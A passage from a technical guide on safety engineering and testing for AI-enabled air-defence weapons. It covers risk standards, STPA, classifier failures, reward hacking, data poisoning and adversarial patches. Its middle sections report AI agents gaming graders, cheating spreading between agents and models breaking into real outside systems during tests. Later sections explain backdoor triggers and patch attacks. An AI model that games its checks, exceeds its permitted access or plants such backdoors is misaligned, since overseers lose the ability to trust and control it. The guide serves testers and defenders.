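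| Negligible | Injury that costs no working days | Less than $100,000 |

It also gets a probability level. The standard defines these levels in words and offers numbers as examples, usually for the life of a single item. The two ratings together give the risk:

| Probability over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
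| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

There is also an "eliminated" level for hazards that can no longer occur. Any other hazard that could kill someone is rated at least medium risk, however unlikely it is. Higher risks must be accepted by more senior officials.

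### How the standard treats software

The standard does not use the probability levels to judge software's contribution to risk. Software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware", in a passage quoted by LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools. Engineers instead combine the severity of the hazard with the amount of control the software has. The result is a criticality index, which determines the "level of rigour", meaning the minimum analysis and testing the software must undergo. For a hazard that could kill someone, the scheme works as follows:

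| Control category | Role of the software | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to act | 1 | Same as above |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands or critical information, with several independent safeguards | 2 | Same, without the code analysis |
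| Influential | Supplies safety information, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting on it | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| No safety impact | Has no part in the hazard | 5 | None |

The standard classifies software as "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous" by whether a safeguard has time to work, whereas Directive 3000.09 uses those terms according to who selects the target. In the airfield battery's supervised mode, the operator has time to check every track when there are five or fewer, so the launch software could count as semi-autonomous under the standard. If twelve drones attack, nobody has time to check seven of them, and the same software is autonomous for those seven. The index is 1 in both cases because a wrong launch could kill a helicopter crew.

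In approval mode, a contractor might claim the redundant category and skip the code analysis. That claim would be hard to defend if the operator sees only the classifier's red symbol, because the operator would then not be an independent safeguard.

Code analysis has limited value for a learned classifier because the code that runs the model may be short and correct while the errors lie in the model's learned weights. A program office can complete every task at index 1 and still know little about which aircraft the classifier will misidentify.

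### Which edition is in force

The 2012 edition, as amended by Change 1, is still current. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) dates Change 1 to 27 September 2023 and lists it as the active version. DeLuca and Vega of the Pentagon's engineering office explained in a briefing that Change 1 added references to civilian harm, including a definition that covers civilian deaths and injuries. A hazard list for the airfield battery should therefore include the village beyond the fence as well as the people on the base.

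A larger revision has been under discussion for years. DeLuca and Vega reported in *MIL-STD-882E* (October 2024) that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Pentagon was still considering whether to revise it, replace it with a non-government standard or combine the two. Officials would issue an edition called 882F only if they chose revision, and the Air Force, which maintains the standard, does not appear to have published one. Program offices should check the Pentagon's standards database before signing a contract.

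### Why a failure probability is hard to assign

Failure rates work well for parts that wear out. An engineer can run 1,000 pumps, count how many fail in a year and expect roughly the same from the next 1,000. Even for such parts, the estimate can be badly wrong. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

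Software does not wear out, and given the same inputs and internal state, it generally does the same thing every time. The Patriot clock at Dhahran had no meaningful probability of failing per hour. Against a Scud, the system would always work after one hour of running and always fail after 100. An analyst needed to estimate the chance that a crew would leave it running that long, which depended on people and orders.

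Testers can measure a learned classifier's error rate, but the rate depends on the mix of pictures in the test. If the classifier mislabels 1 in 100 friendly aircraft as attack drones, the errors might be scattered at random, or they might all involve one type of helicopter seen from the front at dusk. If so, a pilot who flies that helicopter home at dusk every day is in far more danger than the average suggests. Testers also have the separate problem of working out how many pictures they need to establish even the average.

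Multiplying probabilities can make matters worse. Suppose the airfield's helicopters report their positions to the battery as the scouts do, and one report in 1,000 is wrong. With the classifier's error rate of 1 in 100 and an operator who misses one mistake in ten, the chance of a wrong launch on any flight appears to be one in a million:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

If helicopters fly past the battery 500 times over its lifetime while it is in supervised mode, the total probability is about 1 in 2,000. Under the standard's example numbers, that probability would be "remote" and the risk "serious".

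Suppose that an enemy spoofs the satellite signals during a mass attack while two helicopters are in the air. Both position reports are wrong, and the operator is too busy to check either track. Only the classifier can still prevent a wrong launch, so the chance of one is about 2 in 100 in a single attack. That is 40 times the lifetime estimate, and it moves the hazard to "probable" and "high". The only error in the original calculation was the assumption that the three safeguards would fail independently.

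### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) assumes that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. Leveson and Thomas describe an example in which no component failed. Some Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

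STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, sends commands to something and receives feedback about it. The controller's "process model" is whatever it takes to be true about what it controls. Many accidents begin when that model is wrong. The analysis has four steps.

**1. Define the purpose.** The analyst lists the losses that matter, such as a death or a failed mission, and then the hazards. Here a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Its description should not mention a broken part or use the word "unsafe", which adds no information. The analyst then rewrites each hazard as a constraint, so "The battery launches at a friendly aircraft" becomes "The battery must not launch at a friendly aircraft".

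**2. Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who commands whom, with commands running down and feedback running up. It often reveals problems immediately, such as a controller that must decide without the feedback it needs, or two controllers that can send conflicting orders.

**3. The analyst identifies unsafe control actions** by asking how each command could create a hazard. A command may be missing when needed, given when it should not be, or given too early, too late or in the wrong order. A continuous command may also stop too soon or go on too long.

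**4. Explain how each one could happen.** These explanations, called loss scenarios, can involve false feedback, wrong beliefs, misunderstood instructions and commands that never arrive, as well as broken equipment. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that crashed while landing. Vibration in its legs registered as a touchdown, so the computer's model showed the craft on the ground, and the computer switched off the engines in mid-air.

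### Applying the method to the Tornado

In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) analysed the Tornado accident with CAST, an accident investigation procedure related to STPA. The thesis, which Leveson supervised, provides most of what an STPA of the accident would need.

McCarthy lists three hazards: a friendly aircraft is within range of the missile system, the system does not correctly identify it, and the system engages it. Only the last two would qualify under the later STPA handbook, which requires a hazard to be a state that people can avoid. The first is unavoidable because, as McCarthy acknowledges, friendly aircraft must fly near a battery that defends their base.

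The control structure ran from the combined headquarters in Qatar through separate air and land commands. The Tornado's air wing was under the air command, and the Patriot battalion and its battery were under the land command. This separation matters because the people who planned the Tornado's approach did not command the battery beneath it.

Unsafe control actions appear at several levels:

| Way the action was unsafe | Example |
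|---|---|
| Given when it should not have been | The crew launched at a friendly aircraft |
| Missing when needed | The battalion did not tell the battery to narrow its criteria for anti-radiation missiles |
| Too early | The crew launched before the track's changing path could correct the classification |
| Continued too long | The battalion let the battery keep operating without a data link |

The fourth step asks why these actions seemed reasonable at the time. McCarthy's account of the false beliefs is the most useful part of the analysis:

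| Controller | Belief | Feedback that would have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | A missile was attacking, and any friendly aircraft would answer in Mode 4 | A wider picture of the airspace from other units |
| Tornado crew | The transponder was working | A cockpit warning that covered power failures |
| Air wing | The check on the ground was enough, and someone would report later faults | A successful challenge and reply after take-off |
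| Patriot battalion (possibly) | Identification signals would protect friendly aircraft even if the battery was cut off | A report of which codes the battery had loaded |

A list of component failures from the same night would include the transponder's power supply and perhaps the missing communications equipment. It would omit the classification software, the crew and the Tornado's descent, because the software applied its criteria correctly, the crew followed their rules and the descent followed the published procedure. Repairing the transponder would have saved this aircraft, but the next one with a silent transponder would have met the same criteria, rules and approach route.

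The British inquiry had already found most of these factors without STPA, and McCarthy already knew the outcome when analysing the accident. The thesis adds some details that an ordinary investigation could easily miss. For example, ground crew who test a transponder with the same codes they just loaded can show that it works, but not that the codes are right. McCarthy also points out that the battalion could have passed narrower missile criteria over the radio relay for the missile crew to enter by hand.

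Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons, STPA found every scenario that older methods found, plus many more, at a lower cost. Leveson developed the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the studies, so independent comparisons would be more persuasive. STPA also depends on the diagram of the control structure, so an analyst who leaves out the air wing will not find the air wing's mistakes. It produces no probabilities, so a program office needs another way to decide which scenarios to deal with first.

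### A hazard table for the airfield battery

The two approaches work well together because STPA can supply the hazards and scenarios, while 882E supplies the severity ratings and level of rigour and specifies which official must accept the remaining risk. The table below gives five hazards for the fictional battery. It lists an accidental and a hostile cause for each, because the constraint has to hold in both cases. All five hazards could kill someone, so the severity category cannot rank them.

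| Hazard | Accidental cause | Hostile cause | Constraint to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery launches at a friendly aircraft | A faulty receiver puts its reported position 2 km out | An enemy spoofs the satellite signals | No launch at a friendly aircraft, even if its position report is wrong or missing |
| An interceptor comes down on the village | The target turns towards the houses after launch | An enemy deliberately routes drones over the houses | Every interceptor ends its flight over empty ground, even if the operator does not react |
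| An attack drone passes the 1 km line with no launch against it | The classifier scores it below 0.9 | More drones arrive than the operator can approve in time | The base receives a warning about every unengaged track before it reaches 1 km |
| The battery launches after the operator orders a stop | A launch command is already on its way | An intruder delays the stop signal | No launch occurs later than a stated time after the order |
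| The battery runs out of interceptors during an attack | It fires at birds | It fires at cheap decoys | A stated reserve remains unless the operator releases it |

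## How learning systems acquire behaviour nobody intended

In three of the five hazards in the battery's table, a wrong score from the classifier can help cause the harm even if nothing in the classifier has broken. In training, a model can learn any pattern that makes its outputs match the labels or earn a high score, including one its developers would have rejected had they known about it. Early tests often miss such patterns because the tests share the training data's flaws.

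### Accidental features of the training data

Suppose the battery's developers photographed attack drones at a desert test range and birds at a wetland. A classifier could separate the two sets by the colour of the background, without using the shape of the aircraft. It would do very well on the pictures held back for testing, since those came from the same two places.

OpenAI cites a real medical case in which a classifier learned to recognise the hospital where an X-ray was taken instead of the features of the disease. The Department of Defense guidebook gives a hypothetical military example, in which a vehicle stops whenever its camera picks up a certain shade of red, whether or not there is a stop sign.

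The best-known military example is a story that nobody has traced to a documented experiment, and its details vary between versions. In the usual version, an army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones because all the tank pictures were taken in the same weather.

A tester can look for accidental features by changing something that shouldn't matter. If the same drone scores 0.95 against desert and 0.4 against forest, the classifier is using the background. An even simpler check is to erase the drone from the picture and see whether the empty desert still scores as an attack drone. Both checks cover only the features that testers think to vary.

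### Distribution shift

An accidental feature may do no harm until conditions change. Even a classifier that relies on sensible features can fail on pictures unlike those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force trial of an experimental target-recognition program, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, but its stated confidence implied 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data.

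The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear from the trial which of them mattered most. Simpson's remarks also gave no sample size. Military Times later described the 25 percent as accuracy in "real conditions", but the figure came from an experiment. The result is old and covers only one program, so it is a poor guide to how accurate current systems are. The gap between confidence and accuracy still matters, because a launch threshold is reliable only if the confidence score matches how often the classifier is right. If the battery's classifier were wrong as often in unfamiliar conditions, about 75 of every 100 tracks that it labelled "attack drone" with 90 percent confidence would be something else.

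Testers can measure this gap by collecting the pictures that scored about 0.9 and counting how many were labelled correctly. About nine in ten should be correct, and the proportion should be about the same when they repeat the count separately for night, rain, each sensor and each viewing angle. The separate counts matter because an overall average can hide poor results in one condition. Military Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 for Maven, a military program that identifies objects in imagery. Its accuracy was about 60 percent overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, but fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather.

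More varied data would help, but pictures of Russian or Chinese missile launchers are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Developers fill the gaps with artificial images, whose credibility the guidebook lists as a separate problem.

Shift can also come from using a weapon in a new way. American crews learned to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built for fixed targets. They could adapt because they were operating the weapon themselves, but an autonomous weapon in a new role may have nobody who can do the same.

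Once a weapon is in service, correct labels are scarce, so the first sign of shift may be a change in the classifier's output. If the battery normally labels two tracks in 100 as attack drones and suddenly labels ten, either an attack has begun or the classifier is receiving unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can include automatic detection of such inputs among the limits they impose during operation.

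### Rewards that a system can earn without doing the task

Some models learn through reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of labelled examples. The model tries actions, usually in a simulator, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so a model may find a way to score well without doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking or specification gaming.

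Suppose the battery had a learned scheduler that chose which track to engage first, and its developers gave it a point whenever a track vanished from the simulated radar after a launch. Tracks also vanish when birds land, so the scheduler could earn points by launching at birds about to land. Its score would climb throughout training, and a tester would notice the problem only by comparing the score with a separate measure of success, such as how many attack drones reached the simulated fence.

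In 2023 news outlets reported that a simulated US Air Force drone had killed its operator, who kept preventing it from earning points. No such simulation took place. The colonel who had told the story at a conference explained afterwards that it was a thought experiment.

Real evidence comes mainly from language models working as agents, carrying out tasks by issuing commands and running software. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 eventually hacked the reward in every run of one task. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common in a set of tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function as in a second set. The first set may also have been harder, so visibility might not explain the whole difference.

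*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something its users did not want. In one, a model had to answer a series of questions stored in files, but one file was empty. According to the prompt, the grader checked only whether every answer was present and in the right format, so a model could score by inventing an answer. Every leading model tested gamed the specification in most of the settings. The paper also compares four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and finds that gaming rose by between 32 and 170 percent. Forbidding the exploit, or giving the model a way to decline the task, substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

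Rates of reward hacking vary widely between models and tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 percent, depending on the model. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave eight coding models twenty tasks and recorded suspect behaviour on all but two, though some of it was probably ordinary engineering. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which used 21 games, found that a model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. A program office therefore can't assume that a low rate on a published benchmark will hold for its own weapon.

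Good checks can stop a hack from succeeding. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long software projects, 10.2 percent of 1,300 runs delivered work containing a clear attempt to bypass the grader. Layered checks caught all 132 identified cases but did not prevent the attempts. A weapon in combat has no grader to check its actions before they take effect.

### Narrow training with broad effects

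Training can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as recommending that AI enslave humans, to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same kind of training.

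In the team's control experiments, secure code did not have this effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. This suggests that the effect depended on the intent the examples implied. The explanation remains disputed, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates shift substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

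The effect is also less general than the first results implied. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and in most cases developers could avoid it by stopping training earlier. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on detailed measurements of one model. The wider survey is better evidence on that point, but developers still have to measure general behaviour during training to know when to stop.

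Ordinary tests may not reveal unintended behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no harmful answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful when the user was on a fishing trip. A model trained on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations similarly looked safe until a prompt asked for answers in the form of computer code. After any narrow retraining, testers should therefore add inputs that resemble the new training data to their usual questions.

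### Models that entered real systems during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an analysis of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a hacking exercise with a fictional target. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. They did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

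Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into another party's system and stopped after recognising that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort. The abort command did not work, and the model then entered an outside system.

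Anthropic first called these events closer to operational failures, largely because the models' written reasoning kept describing the targets as part of a simulation. On closer study it concluded that the reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue. Its researchers replayed parts of the records with altered evidence. More signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5 until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, and its behaviour depended on permission:

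| Evidence added to the Opus 4.7 record | Replays in which it acted against the real target |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | About 67% |
| A banner stating that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the behaviour and the models were right when they concluded the setting was fake.

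Anthropic found no single cause. It suspects that reward hacking contributed, partly because of results from a separate simulation of an attack on another company. In that simulation, a model that researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the production models did. Anthropic also considers it a mistake to have left certain exercises out of Mythos 5's training, including some that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was blocked. Staff had found the version trained without them more usable.

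Pre-release tests did not reveal behaviour this severe. They had never combined mixed signs about whether the setting was simulated or real with a task that had no permitted solution. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too. It flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when given the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when given only the actions. Testers should judge a model's actions separately from its explanation of them.

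### Cheating that spread between agents

Each of those incidents involved a single agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on groups, with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

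Working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. What agents then saw in the record had an even larger effect:

| What the shared record contained | Agents that cheated |
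|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The last row comes from a separate experiment. It suggests that catching a cheat is not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read the rejected code, perhaps because the code shows them a method that works.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. None of the work was labelled "accepted". Cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12 percent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

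Susceptibility depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also became less common in some conditions. When fresh agents took over a new problem with only the previous agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent among agents with no earlier exposure to cheating. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread by itself in other work.

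### What carries over to weapons

None of these experiments involved a weapon, and their percentages do not show how often one would misbehave. The battery's classifier turns a picture into a score. It has no tools for breaking into a computer, and it cannot read another classifier's work. Narrow training has had broad effects in general-purpose language models, but there is no good reason to expect hostile opinions from a model that only sorts pictures.

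The flaw in rewards carries over to military systems, because any system that learns from points can exploit a badly chosen score. The danger of testing each machine alone also carries over, because drones that share tactics marked as successful might copy one another's shortcuts. This cannot happen when drones exchange only their positions. Testers would need to run tactic-sharing drones as a group, with one bad tactic planted among them.

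The incidents matter most for military software that uses a language model to plan or give orders. Such software would run much of the time in simulators and exercises, where harmful actions have no consequences, and could then treat a live operation as another exercise. The Opus 4.7 replays suggest that telling a model plainly what is forbidden works better than giving it clues about what is real. An instruction is still weaker than a physical or software barrier, since models broke explicit rules in several of the experiments.

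### Learning that continues after fielding

Most learned models stop changing when training ends, but some can keep adjusting their parameters in use. The guidebook calls this dynamic learning and describes it as not yet widespread. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross bare earth.

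Small adjustments can gradually move a system away from the performance it needs, which engineers call drift. In "catastrophic forgetting", new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. Systems are especially likely to lose the ability to handle rare events. If an air-defence battery encountered birds every day and an attack drone once a year, continued learning could make it excellent at recognising birds but poor at recognising drones.

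Testers can detect both problems by keeping a fixed set of pictures, including the rare and important cases, and regularly checking whether the current model's score has fallen on any group of them. The fixed set will not show whether the model is improving at something new, so testers also need fresh examples.

### Feedback from the system's own outputs

A frozen model can still influence its successor. Suppose the battery saves a picture of every track it engages, labels the picture "attack drone" and sends it back for training. If it shoots at a bird, the next classifier will be trained to identify that bird as an attack drone.

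Missing pictures do as much damage. In the battery's figures, five attack drones in 100 score below 0.9. In supervised mode the battery would not engage those five, so their pictures would never enter the collection. Developers who tested the classifier against its own records would find no missed attack drones, although it was still missing five in 100. A model affected by this kind of feedback keeps improving on data it helped to label but not on a sample that people labelled independently. Developers can check for this only if they record where each label came from.

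Filtering training data generated by another model may not keep out that model's unwanted behaviour. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers made a language model misaligned by training it on insecure code. They had it generate sequences of numbers, removed any numbers with known negative associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. Nobody appears to have shown the same effect in a military classifier, but the result is a reason to test a new model's behaviour as well as inspect its training data.

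### Freezing a model or letting it learn

The case for freezing a model is that test results apply only to the version tested. According to the guidebook, those results are only a snapshot once the model changes itself. Two batteries that began with identical software could soon behave differently, and investigators might be unable to reconstruct the version that caused an accident. An enemy could also feed a learning system misleading examples.

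The case for continued learning is that the enemy also adapts. Suppose a new attack drone raises the battery's miss rate from five in 100 to 40 in 100. A frozen classifier will keep missing 40 in 100 until someone updates it, and an enemy who has found the weakness can exploit it every night. Under the guidebook, failing to use dynamic learning where it would have helped is itself a risk, because static systems respond predictably to what an enemy does.

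Learning during operation helps only if the system gets feedback on its errors, and the battery has no quick way to get it. If a drone that it scored as a bird hits a hangar, someone still has to match the wreckage to the right track. Without that work, the classifier would be training on its own unconfirmed classifications.

For launch decisions, the better default is to freeze the model in the field and retrain it elsewhere. Crews can collect pictures, people can label them, and developers can release a new version after retesting. A copy that keeps learning could also run beside the frozen model, scoring the same tracks without being able to launch, so that testers could compare the two before replacing the frozen one. Continued learning is easier to justify where mistakes do little harm and the correct answer arrives quickly, such as in adjusting how fast a camera turns to follow a track.

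## How adversaries manipulate autonomous systems

An enemy can also cause a classifier's errors on purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplies the usual vocabulary for such attacks. "Poisoning" means tampering with the training data or the model itself. "Evasion" means changing only the model's inputs during use so that it gives a wrong answer. A privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data, and "abuse" means turning a system to the attacker's purposes.

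Adversaries can target other parts of an autonomous system besides the model. In work for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Bastian (2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*) identified eight points of attack on a typical battlefield system. The table applies them to the fictional airfield battery and suggests a sign that each attack might leave.

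| Point of attack | Example at the airfield | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, while crews collect training pictures | Enemy drones keep flying past with the same odd marking | Many pictures with one label share an irrelevant detail |
| Sensors | A bright light dazzles the cameras | Picture quality drops in one direction |
| Feed from sensors to storage | Someone alters pictures on their way to the archive | Stored pictures differ from the camera's own copies |
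| Stored training data | An intruder relabels attack drones as birds | Labels change with no matching entry in the log |
| Model | Someone at a supplier swaps the classifier's file | The file no longer matches its recorded fingerprint |
| Feed to the working model | Interference delays the radar tracks | Gaps and late timestamps |
| Model's responses | The enemy sends cheap drones to learn which ones draw fire | Slightly different drones appear and never attack |
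| Objects the model sees in use | Patterned paint hides an attack drone | Camera and radar disagree |

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Poisoned data can give a model a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase in a text or a mark in a picture. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so the model passes them.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to manipulate a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally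 without it, but with 100 the attack failed.

Just 250 documents were enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model, even though they made up only 0.00016 percent of its training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the team gave existing models extra training. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models receive later. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

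Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, demonstrated this with a small classifier of handwritten digits, which is closer to the battery's classifier than a language model is. They added a white patch to the corner of 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The patch then made the classifier read almost any 0 to 4 as a 7. The team also tried it on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried the patch in training:

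| Training data | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s read as 7 |
|---|---|
| Poisoned set alone | 9.8% |
| Poisoned set plus 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| Poisoned set plus 9,000 clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

In the poisoned pictures, the patch always appears on a digit from 0 to 4, so a model trained only on them could associate the label with either the patch or the digit. Clean pictures of the same digits don't have that label, so including them in training leads the model to associate it with the patch.

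Language models behaved in a similar way. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on those lists never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They offer a simple formula for the fraction *L* of the behaviour that passes to the new model:

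L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* express how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500:

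No clean examples: 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

100,000 closely matching clean examples: 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

The constants are illustrative, so the match with 72 percent does not confirm the explanation. The experiments also used small models and data that the team had poisoned itself. Still, they cast doubt on the practice of testing each new batch of data separately. A program office that buys pictures from a contractor might train a trial model on that batch, find nothing wrong and add the batch to its main collection. The backdoor would then appear in a model trained on the whole collection. The office needs to test a model trained on the full mixture, which requires another round of training and testing for each new batch.

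Before mixing pictures from different sources, developers can also remove details that identify the source, such as borders and camera stamps. Clarke and colleagues suggest this kind of defence but have not tested it. Removing these details may discard useful information, and it would not remove a trigger painted on the drone itself.

### Compromised suppliers and components

An attacker who cannot access the training data may be able to tamper with other software through the company or volunteer that supplies it. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer before inserting the backdoor. Freund became suspicious because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

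The standard defence is to keep a list of every component and install only files with a valid digital signature. A signature identifies who released a file but does not show that the file is safe. The malicious versions of XZ, for example, came through the project's normal release process. Buyers of critical software also need to rebuild it from source code and compare the result with the supplier's file, which takes skilled staff and access that vendors may refuse. Microchips are even harder to check. A thorough inspection can destroy the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample.

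### Printed patterns and decoys

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that exploits details a model responds to and a person would ignore. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed patches to hide a car from a detector used on aerial images. They had full knowledge of the detector, including its internal parameters. In simulation, strips placed around the car worked best, reducing the detector's scores by about 86 percent. Outdoors, a patch on the roof worked better, reducing the score by roughly 66 to 80 percent. Accounting for weather when designing the patches did not necessarily help.

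Defenders can search images for adversarial patches. *APRICOT*, a public collection from 2019, contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes. *Segment and Complete* (2021) used these photographs to test a program that finds a patch and removes it from the picture. The program adds processing time to every picture and may also remove a genuine marking that the classifier needs.

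Decoys work on people as well as on machine-learning models. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian crews have laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising aircraft disguised this way, although she gave no error rate.

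The main defence against both patterns and decoys is a second kind of sensor, but designers have to decide what happens when the two disagree. Suppose the battery gained a classifier that used only radar data, had the same error rates as the camera classifier, and made its mistakes independently:

| Rule for launching | Friendly aircraft that wrongly qualify | Attack drones missed |
|---|---|---|
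| Camera alone | 1 in 100 | 5 in 100 |
| Both must agree | 1 in 10,000 | About 10 in 100 |
| Either is enough | About 2 in 100 | 1 in 400 |

Requiring the camera and radar to agree before launching an interceptor protects friendly aircraft, but it also lets an enemy hide a drone by fooling only the camera. If a detection by either sensor is enough to trigger a launch, a decoy that fools only the radar can draw an interceptor.

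### Jammed and false navigation signals

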